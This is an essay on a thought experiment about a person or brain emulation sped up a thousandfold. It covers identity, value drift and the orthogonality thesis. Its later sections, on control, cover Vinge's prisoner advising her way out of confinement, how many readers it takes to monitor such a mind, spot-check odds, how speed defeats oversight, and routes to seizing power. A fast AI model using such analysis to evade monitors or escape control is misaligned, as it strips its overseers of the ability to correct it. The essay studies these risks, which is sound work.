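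He might reply that evolution has already found the best level, that the transition would be too burdensome, that the risks are too great, or that the change would replace people instead of improving them. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment. A poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. If adding more poison to prevent this seems absurd, then being cleverer is apparently worth the burdens and risks.

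Bostrom and Ord were mainly concerned with the consequences for society, but they say their test also works for an individual's choice about herself. The test is much less useful for a thousandfold change. They concede in a footnote that it will tend to give "a less definite verdict" on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

A made-up curve shows the problem. Let *x* be a person's intelligence, with 1 as the present level, and let the value of her life be

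V(*x*) = *x*(200 − *x*)

At the present level V is 199. It falls to about 179 if she loses a tenth of her intelligence and rises to about 219 if she gains a tenth, so anyone who opposed both changes would rightly fail the test. But V peaks at *x* = 100 and falls to −800,000 at *x* = 1,000. The test can show that V rises with a small increase from the present level, but not how far it keeps rising. Agar therefore passes the test, since he agrees that people would gain from being somewhat cleverer.

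She might try to get there in small steps, testing each one. Ten doublings, or 73 increases of 10 percent, would make her about a thousand times more intelligent. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, recommends something like this as a way around Agar's objections, and people could stop if the results began to get worse. But he spreads the steps over many generations so that no adult goes through a radical change. His route might eventually lead to enhanced minds, but the woman in the thought experiment would die before the process was complete.

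### Why did evolution not do it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) take the appeal to evolution more seriously. They recommend that anyone considering enhancing a human trait first ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers, so an old trade-off no longer makes sense. People may want something other than the survival and reproduction that evolution favours. Or evolution may have lacked the necessary materials or tools.

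A modest increase in brain growth does well by this standard. Aaronson mentioned two limits on brain size, the brain's energy use and the narrow birth canal. The brain is 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and 60 percent in newborns. Both limits matter less now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections.

We lack a thousandfold speed-up for a different reason. Neurons cannot run that fast, so evolution never had the option, though engineers with computer chips might. That does not establish that we would be better off with it. Human thought also has to keep pace with muscles and with the other people we depend on, and our patience, need for company and tendency to get bored presumably suit that pace. Chips would remove the limit on speed without adjusting any of these. For a similar reason, Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about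 drugs that reduce sleep. Sleep saves energy, which most people no longer need to save, but it also has other functions that nobody fully understands.

### One day at a thousandfold speed

Suppose the woman is now an emulation with a robot body, and nothing else runs at her speed. She experiences a thousand days for every day that passes around her.

Her kitchen seems silent to her. The note orchestras tune to vibrates 440 times a second, but for her each vibration lasts more than two seconds, which is far too slow to hear as sound. She can't hear voices for the same reason. If her eyes work like ours, they receive only a thousandth of the usual light in each subjective second, so a bright office looks little brighter than a moonlit field. Engineers could give her a brighter picture and turn speech into text, but raising her arm would still seem to take eight minutes.

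At eight o'clock a friend comes for coffee and stays for half an hour, which is nearly 21 days to her. He talks for half of that time and says about 2,250 words, which she could read in ten minutes of her own time. She can do other things between the words, and people have kept up close friendships by letter despite long gaps between replies, but in those friendships both people waited, and here only she does. The visit is a pleasant half-hour for him. If he comes every week, she waits about 19 subjective years between visits.

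Some waits would be distressing as well as dull. If he is expecting the result of a medical test in two days, she experiences five and a half years of worry about him. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as five years' worth of suffering. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* applies the idea to animals and concludes that, other things being equal, those with faster experience probably suffer more in the same minute of pain. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Welfare and felt duration* that we have no account of felt duration on which it plausibly determines how good or bad an experience is. The same dispute applies to her pleasures, so a thousand subjective days may not contain a thousand days' worth of happiness.

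She would have plenty to read at first. Reading one novel per subjective day, she would finish a thousand by the next morning, but the two years between a favourite author's books would feel like two thousand. She would have to make most of her own entertainment, and her creativity would help. Bostrom expects a larger mind to find more projects worth starting. But he also says that long life and intelligence are worth more to someone with the emotional capacity to enjoy them, and the thought experiment does not give her that capacity.

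Bostrom answers the objection that a lone posthuman would have no equals by saying that there need not be only one. He assumes a society of posthumans, in surroundings that suit them as ours suit us, so his conclusion doesn't cover this woman. If she had companions at her own speed, in a simulated world that kept pace with them, breakfast would be ordinary, and she would be cut off only from the people she had left behind.

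Being able to switch her speed on and off would change her situation more than extra intelligence would. If she could slow down whenever she liked, she could hear her friend's voice and drink coffee with him at his pace. But an eight-hour working day at full speed would still last 11 months for her. If she quarrelled with her husband at breakfast, she would come home having had most of a year to forgive him or to brood, while he was still upset about that morning. One fast hour a week would take her away for six weeks at a time, and some sailors' marriages survive absences like that. One fast minute would give her most of a day to think over a difficult decision, with almost no downside for anyone. Speed used like that would very probably be good for her, but permanent speed without companions would probably be very bad, whatever she achieved with it.

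### Would she survive the change?

A change can be good for a person only if she survives it. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who gradually turns into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have the better life, but Bloggs doesn't benefit if he loses every memory and trait that made him Bloggs. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman need not be like that, because a person can gain abilities and keep her memories. Her identity is safest if she freely chooses each step, changes gradually, keeps many of her relationships and basic desires, can still use her old abilities from time to time, and can see the change as part of her life story.

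A switch would help her meet several of these conditions. She could also make the change gradually in her own experience without taking long in outside time. If she doubled her speed ten times and spent a subjective year at each setting, the whole process would take about one year of outside time, including less than nine hours at the last setting.

The greater threat is how much time she then lives through. Agar doubts that human memory can sustain one identity for more than about two hundred years, and at full speed she would reach that point in 73 days. Danaher's *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) describes the reasoning: people rebuild their memories each time they recall them, using the mental resources they have then, so a transformed mind may not rebuild the old life faithfully. The Notre Dame reviewer calls this speculative, since an enhancement could strengthen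 memory too. Bostrom adds that adults remember almost nothing of early childhood, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child. The comparison helps, but a small child has few settled projects or commitments to lose, whereas the woman may have a marriage, a career and a half-finished book. Those are also what would be most likely to seem trivial to her after two hundred years, even if her moral values hadn't changed.

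Uploading raises a separate question, which is whether the emulation would be the same person. An essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes two leading accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological account, it is an overlapping chain of mental states, so a good enough emulation of the woman could be her. On the animalist account, she is a living organism, and uploading does not move an organism onto the chip. If the copying destroys her brain, then on that account she has died, and the emulation is a different, much faster thinker with her memories. If the copying leaves her brain intact, she still thinks at her old speed, and someone else has the thousand years.

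If she does not survive, the good life that follows does not compensate her, though she might still want it to exist, as a parent wants a child to do well. Bostrom and Ord mention a moral view on which we have reasons to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but no general reason to create new happy people. On that view, her successor's happiness could not justify ending her life. Once the successor exists, however, her interests count as much as anyone's. If the successor is lonely, we can't dismiss her loneliness as something she chose, because a different person agreed to the procedure.

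## Would it keep the values it started with?

Suppose the enhanced woman survives the change and was a decent person before it. She kept her promises, loved her husband and friends, gave some money to charity, and would never have harmed a stranger for her own gain. The value problem is whether she would still be like that after a year at full speed, or a thousand subjective years. The procedure might damage her values, or centuries of thinking might change them. Her values might also survive intact but guide her badly in situations no human has faced.

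### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

The best-known reason to doubt that a much wiser person would be a much better one is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Intelligence and final goals are called orthogonal because they can be pictured as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on an island.

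The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill does not determine which ends to pursue. He draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because it only requires that some desires could be strong enough to override any motivation that comes from beliefs.

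Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

Under the orthogonality thesis, a kind superintelligence is as possible as a cruel one, so the thesis does not predict that a decent person will turn bad. Extra intelligence would not by itself remove the woman's affection for other people, but it would not restore that affection if the procedure damaged it. Bostrom thinks an emulation might inherit a person's motives and keep some of them through later enhancement, but he warns that uploading or enhancement could easily corrupt them, depending on how engineers did it.

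Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Many of them reply that a better reasoner would see moral truths more clearly and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to hold the same values.

This reply depends on three assumptions, which Dung sets out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Moral realism must be true, a superintelligence must be able to discover the moral truths, and moral internalism must be true. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two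 opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

Dung argues that the reply fails even if all these premises are true. Suppose a professor of ethics can always say what morality requires but doesn't care. A strict internalist would say that his moral judgements aren't genuine, since genuine ones would motivate him. But that changes only how we describe the professor, not how badly he behaves. Likewise, a superintelligence that reasoned well about ethics could still kill everyone, whether or not its moral judgements counted as genuine.

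Others object to separating intelligence from goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis only requires it to mean planning skill, but a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and a generally intelligent machine could ask whether its goals made sense. Dung answers that it could ask but would have no reason to change its goals, since doing so would usually set back the ones it already has.

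*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the complete separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that people learn to respond to facts and to moral considerations together, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

These objections are stronger for a person than for a machine that wants only one thing. Dung accepts that intelligence and final goals might be linked in humans even if they are independent in AI. A person has many goals, and one of them is often to do the right thing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether future people will agree on what is good, distinguishes two ways of wanting this. Some people want to do whatever is best, and would change course if they learned they had been wrong about what that was. Others want particular things, such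 as helping the poor, which they happen to believe are best. Better reasoning could change what the first kind of person does, but the second might accept that they had been wrong and carry on as before. Forethought suspects that few people today belong to the first group.

Even if the woman discovered the moral truth and followed it, she might not be aligned with the people around her, and her goodness might not reassure them. Forethought argues that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, or even alien. Her friends could not follow a thousand years of argument, so they might be unable to tell whether she had become good or gone mad. *Against Coercion* accepts the same consequence for AI, arguing that it would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers liked them.

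### Moral judgement outside its usual range

Someone with good intentions can still do harm through poor judgement. Some AI safety researchers argue that people have counterparts to many of the faults they look for in machines, and they call these human safety problems. One is distribution shift, since people learn to be fair mostly among equals and may not stay fair when they deal with people who are not. Power may also corrupt people who behaved well without it, and someone excited by a new technology may build it before thinking through the consequences. The enhanced woman would face all of these problems at once, and she could invent things faster than her neighbours could discuss them.

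For example, suppose she is running a game on a very powerful computer and finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. May she switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, if she never intends to reopen it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Instinct is a poor guide because nothing like this has happened to anyone. Leaving the game running might also be wrong, since the computer might do more good if used for something else.

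People disagree about whether reflection or gut instinct is the safer check in such cases. Those who favor instinct argue that reflection can lead to almost any conclusion. Someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and revulsion may be the only thing that stops him. Those who favor reflection argue that instincts are only as good as the experience that trained them, so they are least reliable in the strange situations where a powerful mind would need them most. A reasonable compromise is for such a mind to use each to check the other, distrusting any theory that horrifies it but also asking whether the horror comes only from unfamiliarity.

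Direct experience sometimes corrects a judgment that knowledge and reflection have not. The journalist Christopher Hitchens knew the facts about waterboarding and had argued that it fell short of torture. Thinking further about those facts had not changed his mind. In 2008 he underwent waterboarding himself, lasted a few seconds, and wrote that it was torture.

A thousandfold speed-up would make it harder for instinct and experience to restrain the woman's reflection. Her feelings about people come from living with them, which would continue at the old pace. After a year, she would have done a thousand years of thinking but had only one more year of shared meals, quarrels and apologies to test her theories against.

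Companions who think at her speed would help, especially in a familiar and supportive simulated world where she could try strange experiences one at a time, when she felt ready. But people often understand a situation better when they are in it than when they think about it from somewhere sheltered, as Hitchens found.

### Would two good people still agree after long reflection?

Suppose the woman's judgement holds up and she spends centuries working out what she really values. In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether other people would like the result. He starts from Yudkowsky's argument about AI that human values are fragile, meaning that if a very powerful mind pursued goals only slightly different from ours, the future might contain almost nothing we consider worthwhile.

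Two goals can lead to the same actions in everyday life but very different ones at the extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Today both would pay for malaria nets. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

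Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply to machines and not to people. Humans resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI, but he sees no proof that they are similar enough to be exempt from it. Most people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many human values are also self-interested, so Bob and Sally may each still want things for themselves after reflecting.

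Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt the argument's assumptions. Taken to their limit, they would mean that the woman could not trust even herself, which he does not believe. Her values might change slightly if she read a book, fell in love or had indigestion, so by the strictest standard only her present self would be fit to hold power. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with vast power than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

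Forethought uses an analogy to explain why present moral agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after more reflection. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they went. But if their directions differ by even 5 degrees, they will be almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Most people have done little moral reflection, so they are still near the start. People who could also redesign their own minds might diverge even faster.

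Forethought adds that people agree partly because disagreeing would hurt their interests. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the Church had endorsed until then. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The enhanced woman would need other people's good opinion much less, at least in work that required no laboratories or factories. Some of her decency may have depended on that need, and neither she nor her friends could know how much until the need was gone.

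It may also be hard to say whether her values have failed. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify putting the partner's interests first. The enhanced woman might reach that point and give the money to charity instead. Her husband would probably say that he had lost his wife, even though a strict utilitarian would say that she had improved.

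Carlsmith's argument is most worrying when applied to a mind that has enormous power and pursues a single goal as far as it can. Most people instead want many different things and are satisfied with a reasonable amount of each. If the woman stayed like that, her values could move far from her neighbours' without making her a threat to them.

### Is a copy of a person aligned with that person?

Some writers think brain emulation could create a powerful mind that people can trust. They argue that a stronger mind can share nearly the same values as a weaker one, because we could in principle copy somebody's brain and run the copy faster. The copy would remember the same childhood and love the same people, and it would probably feel protective towards the original. These writers accept that a copy might rebel if the original made it work constantly for no reward, and that a copy running ten thousand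 times faster than everything around it might go insane. They also accept that a copy would drift away from the original over time unless it kept studying her.

Critics reply that having human values does not make someone aligned with other humans. Stalin had human values, and a faithful copy of a tyrant like him would still be a tyrant, but a faster one. People need locks and police because they often want things at each other's expense, and they rarely care about someone else's good as much as their own unless they love that person.

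Both sides can be right, because a mind is always aligned with someone in particular. A copy of Stalin might be perfectly aligned with Stalin and a disaster for everyone else. A copy of the decent woman would be a much better starting point, but she has ordinary selfish wishes too, and nobody has seen how she would act if no one could refuse her.

Even a perfect copy could come into conflict with its original, because many values refer to the person who has them. If a woman wants to live with her husband, her copy will want to live with him too, and the two will disagree about which of them should.

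### A thousand years of drift

A simple calculation shows why a long subjective life matters. Suppose the woman's values have a fixed chance *p* of changing seriously in each subjective year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance that her values last *n* years without a serious change is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* used here are made up, since nobody has measured the real one.

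| Yearly chance of a serious change | Values survive 50 years | Values survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |

If people had a 0.1 percent chance of losing their values each year, 19 in 20 would still have them after fifty years. With the same chance in each subjective year, the enhanced woman would probably lose hers within one ordinary year, because she would live through about a thousand subjective years in that time. At 1 percent, she would have an even chance of losing them within 69 subjective years, or 25 ordinary days.

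These figures depend on how much time she spends at full speed. If she ran at full speed for only one hour a week, she would live through about six fast years in each outside year. Even with a 1 percent risk of losing her values in each fast year, she would have a 94 percent chance of keeping them through all six.

The formula also assumes that the risk in each year is known and independent of what happened in earlier years. But we would not know how stable her character was. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that her yearly risk is 0.01 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average is 0.505 percent, and with that number the formula gives her values a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct answer is about 45 percent, because if her yearly risk is the lower one, her values will probably last the whole time. Each year without a change would also be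 evidence that her risk was the lower one.

The risk might also fall with age, since adults' values seem to change less than children's. If it began at 0.1 percent and halved every subjective century, her values would have an 87 percent chance of lasting the thousand years, instead of 37 percent. But the risk could rise, because one change might lead to others, as when someone who has stopped caring about honesty no longer listens to honest friends. The ability to edit her own mind would add a source of change that no human has faced.

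She might also protect her values deliberately. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An emulation could store a copy of itself from the first day and consult it every subjective decade. But Bostrom also observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are, which also makes them hard to protect.

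Drift can also improve values. Someone in 1700 who fixed their values for a thousand years might have locked in an acceptance of slavery. Suppose that the yearly risk of a serious change is 0.1 percent and that half of all serious changes are improvements. Then there is a 68 percent chance that her values either last the thousand years or first change for the better.

It is hard to decide what counts as an improvement. The woman's approval of her new values would prove as little as that of the converts in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, because she would be judging by those same values. Forethought makes the same point about history. People in any society would find that past values had been moving towards their own, so modern people's belief that morality has progressed proves little. It would be more convincing if the woman's earlier self agreed with the change after having time to hear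 the reasons. The stored copy from the first day could provide that test, and the woman would have to decide what to do if the copy disagreed.

### Evidence from ordinary people

Experiments on intelligence and cooperation offer some encouragement. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos divided participants into higher- and lower-intelligence groups that were otherwise similar, and had them play repeatedly. Cooperation started at about the same rate in both kinds of group, then rose to almost 100 percent in the more intelligent groups and fell in the less intelligent ones. The published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and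 Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), reports that intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a quick gain against later losses.

This suggests that intelligent players were better at seeing that cooperation paid, which is different from being kinder. The enhanced woman might find that it no longer paid. Suppose that in each round both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray, and that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. If her partner would never forgive a betrayal, she can have 3 points every round, or 5 once and 1 from then on. Let *d* be how much a point in the next round is worth to her compared with a point now. Cooperation pays if

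3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. Someone who plays once a week, and values a reward 5 percent less for each year she has to wait, has a *d* of about 0.999, so she cooperates. At a thousandfold speed, the week between rounds lasts 19 subjective years. If she discounts at the same rate by her own clock, *d* falls to 0.37, and betrayal pays. A decent woman might keep her word anyway, but the experiment cannot tell us that, because the participants had a selfish reason to cooperate.

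It may also matter that everyone would know how intelligent she was. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when told about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when the partners were less able. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. When the two outcomes paid nearly equally, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination broke down.

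The evidence on creativity is weaker. In *The Dark Side of Creativity*, Gino and Ariely (2012) reported that people with creative personalities cheated more in experiments, and that creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did. They suggested that creative people are better at finding excuses for what they want to do. Martin Storme and colleagues published a meta-analysis, *Creativity and unethicality*, in 2021. According to PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical*, it covered 36 studies with 6,783 participants and found that the two traits tend to go together, though several of the individual studies had found no link.

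*The Dark Side of Creativity* should carry little weight unless independent researchers can reproduce it, because other work by Gino and Ariely has been discredited. In 2021 a journal retracted another 2012 paper by Gino, Ariely and three colleagues because it contained fabricated data. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct, including in a different paper on dishonesty and creativity, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino and Ariely both deny falsifying data. Reis (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about creativity in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*. In workplace research, ethical behaviour and leadership were associated with more creativity across 278 results from 23 articles. It is still plausible that creativity helps people excuse dishonesty, and a mind that could invent a good justification for anything would need some other reason to behave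 well.

The most famous experiment on power is no more reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards became cruel, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. For decades people cited it as proof that power corrupts ordinary people, but recordings later showed that his team had encouraged the guards to be tough. In a similar study that Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran with the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The history of dictators looks like stronger evidence that power corrupts, but most dictators sought absolute power, so they may have been unusual to begin with.

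We would learn little about a thousandfold change even from excellent studies of this kind. They compare people within the ordinary human range, and a trend across that range may flatten or reverse outside it. Separate findings on intelligence and creativity are also hard to combine, because the two overlap only partly. Reis cites a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The more intelligent players in the cooperation experiments were grouped with people of similar intelligence, but the enhanced woman would have no equals unless somebody else were enhanced too. The studies also mostly compare different people at one time. To learn how greater intelligence changes someone's values, researchers would have to make people more intelligent and then follow them for years.

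## Could other people hold it in check?

Nobody can promise that the enhanced woman's values would last or that her judgement would hold up in strange situations, so it matters whether other people could correct or stop her. This is the control problem. Ordinary people keep one another in check fairly well. Many are selfish, deluded or careless, but very few do lasting damage to the world.

### What keeps ordinary people in check

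One reason is that people are roughly equal. The cleverest person alive can't outthink everyone else put together, and the strongest is vulnerable while asleep. People also live at the same pace, so a fraudster who needs a year to set up a scheme gives the auditors a year to notice it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Dictators also die, usually within a few decades of taking power. Law depends on these limits, because a court can punish only people whom the police can catch.

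After a thousandfold gain, the woman would no longer think at the same pace as other people, and most of their equality in anything that depends on thinking would be gone. Her physical advantages would be much smaller. If she is an emulation, an ordinary person with an axe could break the computer she runs on. She would not age, so nobody could count on outliving her, but she would still need electricity, spare parts, and other people to do laboratory work.

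Courts could still give her orders, but they would seem very slow to her. A judge who grants an emergency order within a day gives her 2.7 subjective years to prepare, and a year-long trial lasts a thousand years for her.

### Vinge's prisoner

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge replied by imagining a person confined at home with only limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

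How easily keepers could hold someone with enhanced intelligence depends greatly on how fast she thinks. At a million times normal speed, five years of planning takes less than three minutes of the keepers' time, but at a thousand times it takes about 44 hours. That is long enough for them to think over a piece of advice, show it to an expert and turn it down. The enhanced woman is therefore much easier to hold than Vinge's prisoner, though she could spend 2.7 years improving her next suggestion for every day they spent considering the last one.

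Vinge also expected a mind that was merely fast to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the speed he assumed, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years. The woman would take 57 ordinary years to experience that much time, so her keepers could not simply wait for her to burn out.

The thought experiment does not prove that escape is inevitable. Prisoners serving life sentences have decades to think, but few escape, because thinking alone does not unlock a door. Vinge's prisoner has a better chance because her keepers want her advice, and good advice changes what they do. They could reduce the danger by accepting only answers they can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. But advice on running an economy or treating a disease is harder to check, and it is also what people would most want from her.

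Vinge saw a similar trade-off in building rules into a superhuman mind. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour people who built more dangerous minds.

### How many people would it take to watch her?

Suppose her keepers want to read everything she thinks. Nobody knows how to turn an emulated brain's activity into readable text, but assume the keepers can, and that each reader can keep up with thoughts at an ordinary person's pace. She produces a thousand hours of thought every hour, so the keepers need about 1,000 readers at a time. Covering the whole week takes about 4,200 people working 40 hours each.

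A government could afford that, but the delay is a bigger problem. A reader takes an hour to get through an hour of her thought, and in that time she does another six weeks of thinking. Each reader also sees only a fragment, eight hours out of 8,000 in a full shift, so a hundred readers could each see part of a plan without any of them seeing enough to recognise it.

Summaries a tenth as long as the original would cut the staff from 3,000 to 300, but somebody has to write them, and if she does, she decides what to leave out.

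Spot checks need fewer people. If the keepers read a random share *f* of her hours of thinking, and a harmful plan takes *k* separate hours, the chance that they read at least one of those *k* hours is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Share of her thoughts read | Readers, in shifts | 10-hour plan | 100-hour plan | 1,000-hour plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 30 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
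| 10% | 300 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are less encouraging than they look, because she would finish even the 1,000-hour plan in one hour of outside time and might act on it before the readers found it. Like tax audits, spot checks would then deter her only if she expected to be around for the penalty. The formula also assumes that a reader who sees part of a plan would recognize it, which is reasonable if she is only fast but doubtful if she is a quality superintelligence.

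Guards who thought as fast as she did would remove the delay, and one guard could do the work of a thousand ordinary readers. But the keepers would then have to trust the guard. They might choose someone they had made faster but no more creative. Recognising a bad plan often takes less talent than devising one, and such a guard would be closer to a person they already understood.

Employers check their employees' work rather than their thoughts. If the woman could send out text only as fast as one person can read it, three people working in shifts could check all of it, however much she thought in between. But she would have about six weeks to compose what they read in an hour, which would put her in the same position as Vinge's prisoner.

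Her keepers could also let her run at full speed for only one hour a week. She would produce 1,000 hours' worth of thought in that hour, and 25 full-time readers could read it all before the next one. Her keepers would be giving up more than 99 percent of what she could do, which is easy to accept if she is the only enhanced mind but much harder if a rival country has one running day and night.

### Seizing power, drifting into it, and accidents

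How much supervision she needs depends on what might go wrong. She might take power on purpose, gain it unintentionally, or cause a disaster by mistake.

To seize power, she would have to overcome her dependence on other people. She could try to persuade them, since she could give her full attention to about a thousand telephone calls at once, but they could hang up or call the police. Forethought is concerned that AI could let someone do without supporters altogether. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need anyone's consent, and strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. A plotter would not have to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the way.

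Forethought's scenario requires AI far more capable than today's, and institutions that have given it critical jobs. The enhanced woman would be far more dangerous with loyal machines, because without them even a brilliant conspirator has to recruit people. She might need fewer people well before full automation, though. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post about an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, argues that as such abilities spread, a smaller coalition can disrupt politics by attacking valuable computer systems at the right moment. This is a forecast, and disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

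Power can also build up without anyone planning it. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a tax office each sensibly let the woman write their software because hers is better and cheaper. After some years nobody else understands the programs, so none of the three can dismiss her without putting its work at risk, although she has never threatened anyone.

A small lead can also grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if growth is faster than exponential, an early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose two countries each double their output every ten years, and one is a year ahead. The leader stays about 7 percent richer. Now suppose each country's output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time and *T* is a date that comes one year later for the second country. Output then grows faster and faster as *t*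 approaches *T*. When the leader is ten years from its date, it is 10 percent richer. With one year left it is twice as rich, and with five weeks left it is about eleven times as rich. No real economy could follow that curve to the end. The woman's lead could grow in the same way if she spent her earnings on more computing power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In the software example, correction fails because dismissing her has become too expensive, but the harm may be no worse than high prices. A mistake on her part would be worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that several parties can lose control together without another party gaining it. In its example, three companies handled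 88 percent of the traffic from businesses that had built language models into their own products, so a failure at one company could affect many customers at once. The hospital, the bank and the tax office would be exposed to her mistakes in the same way.

Experts take the concentration of power seriously as a near-term risk from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, those who rated this risk gave an 18 percent chance that AI-driven concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and 11 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. These estimates are opinions, and "catastrophic"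 covered anything from financial losses above $100 billion to more than a million deaths or permanent authoritarian rule. One participant argued that the people who develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, a reason that would also apply to the woman.

Accidents can happen without ambition or dependence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, hopes that people will make themselves smarter before they try to build it. In the comments on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader objected that if even the nicest human became superintelligent and ran for millions of subjective years, she could accidentally wipe out everyone else, perhaps with a little physics experiment. The reader suggested that people are fairly safe from one another today only because differences in power are limited. Another reader replied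 that a vastly more capable mind would also be much better at foreseeing and preventing such mistakes.

Either reader could be right, depending on how quickly her care improved compared with the size of what she attempted. To have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for one ordinary year, she would have to keep the risk in each of her thousand subjective years to about one in 100,000. This may be less demanding than it sounds, because thinking about a physics experiment harms nobody. If she ran one dangerous experiment a month, she would have 82 subjective years to study the risks of each, far longer than any human laboratory takes. Software is more worrying, because she could write and release it at her own speed, without a month's wait that made her reconsider.

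### What other people could still withhold

Sceptics reasonably reply that faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a job, so she could not build a factory or move an army much faster than anyone else. Others would have time to see such things happening even if they could not follow her reasoning.

She would also run on hardware that somebody supplies, so an argument about confined AI would apply to her too. A comment on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a film about fast minds held by slow ones, argues that a confined machine has only the computing power people give it, so humanity as a whole has more until the machine has taken over part of the world, and that doing so is much of the difficulty.

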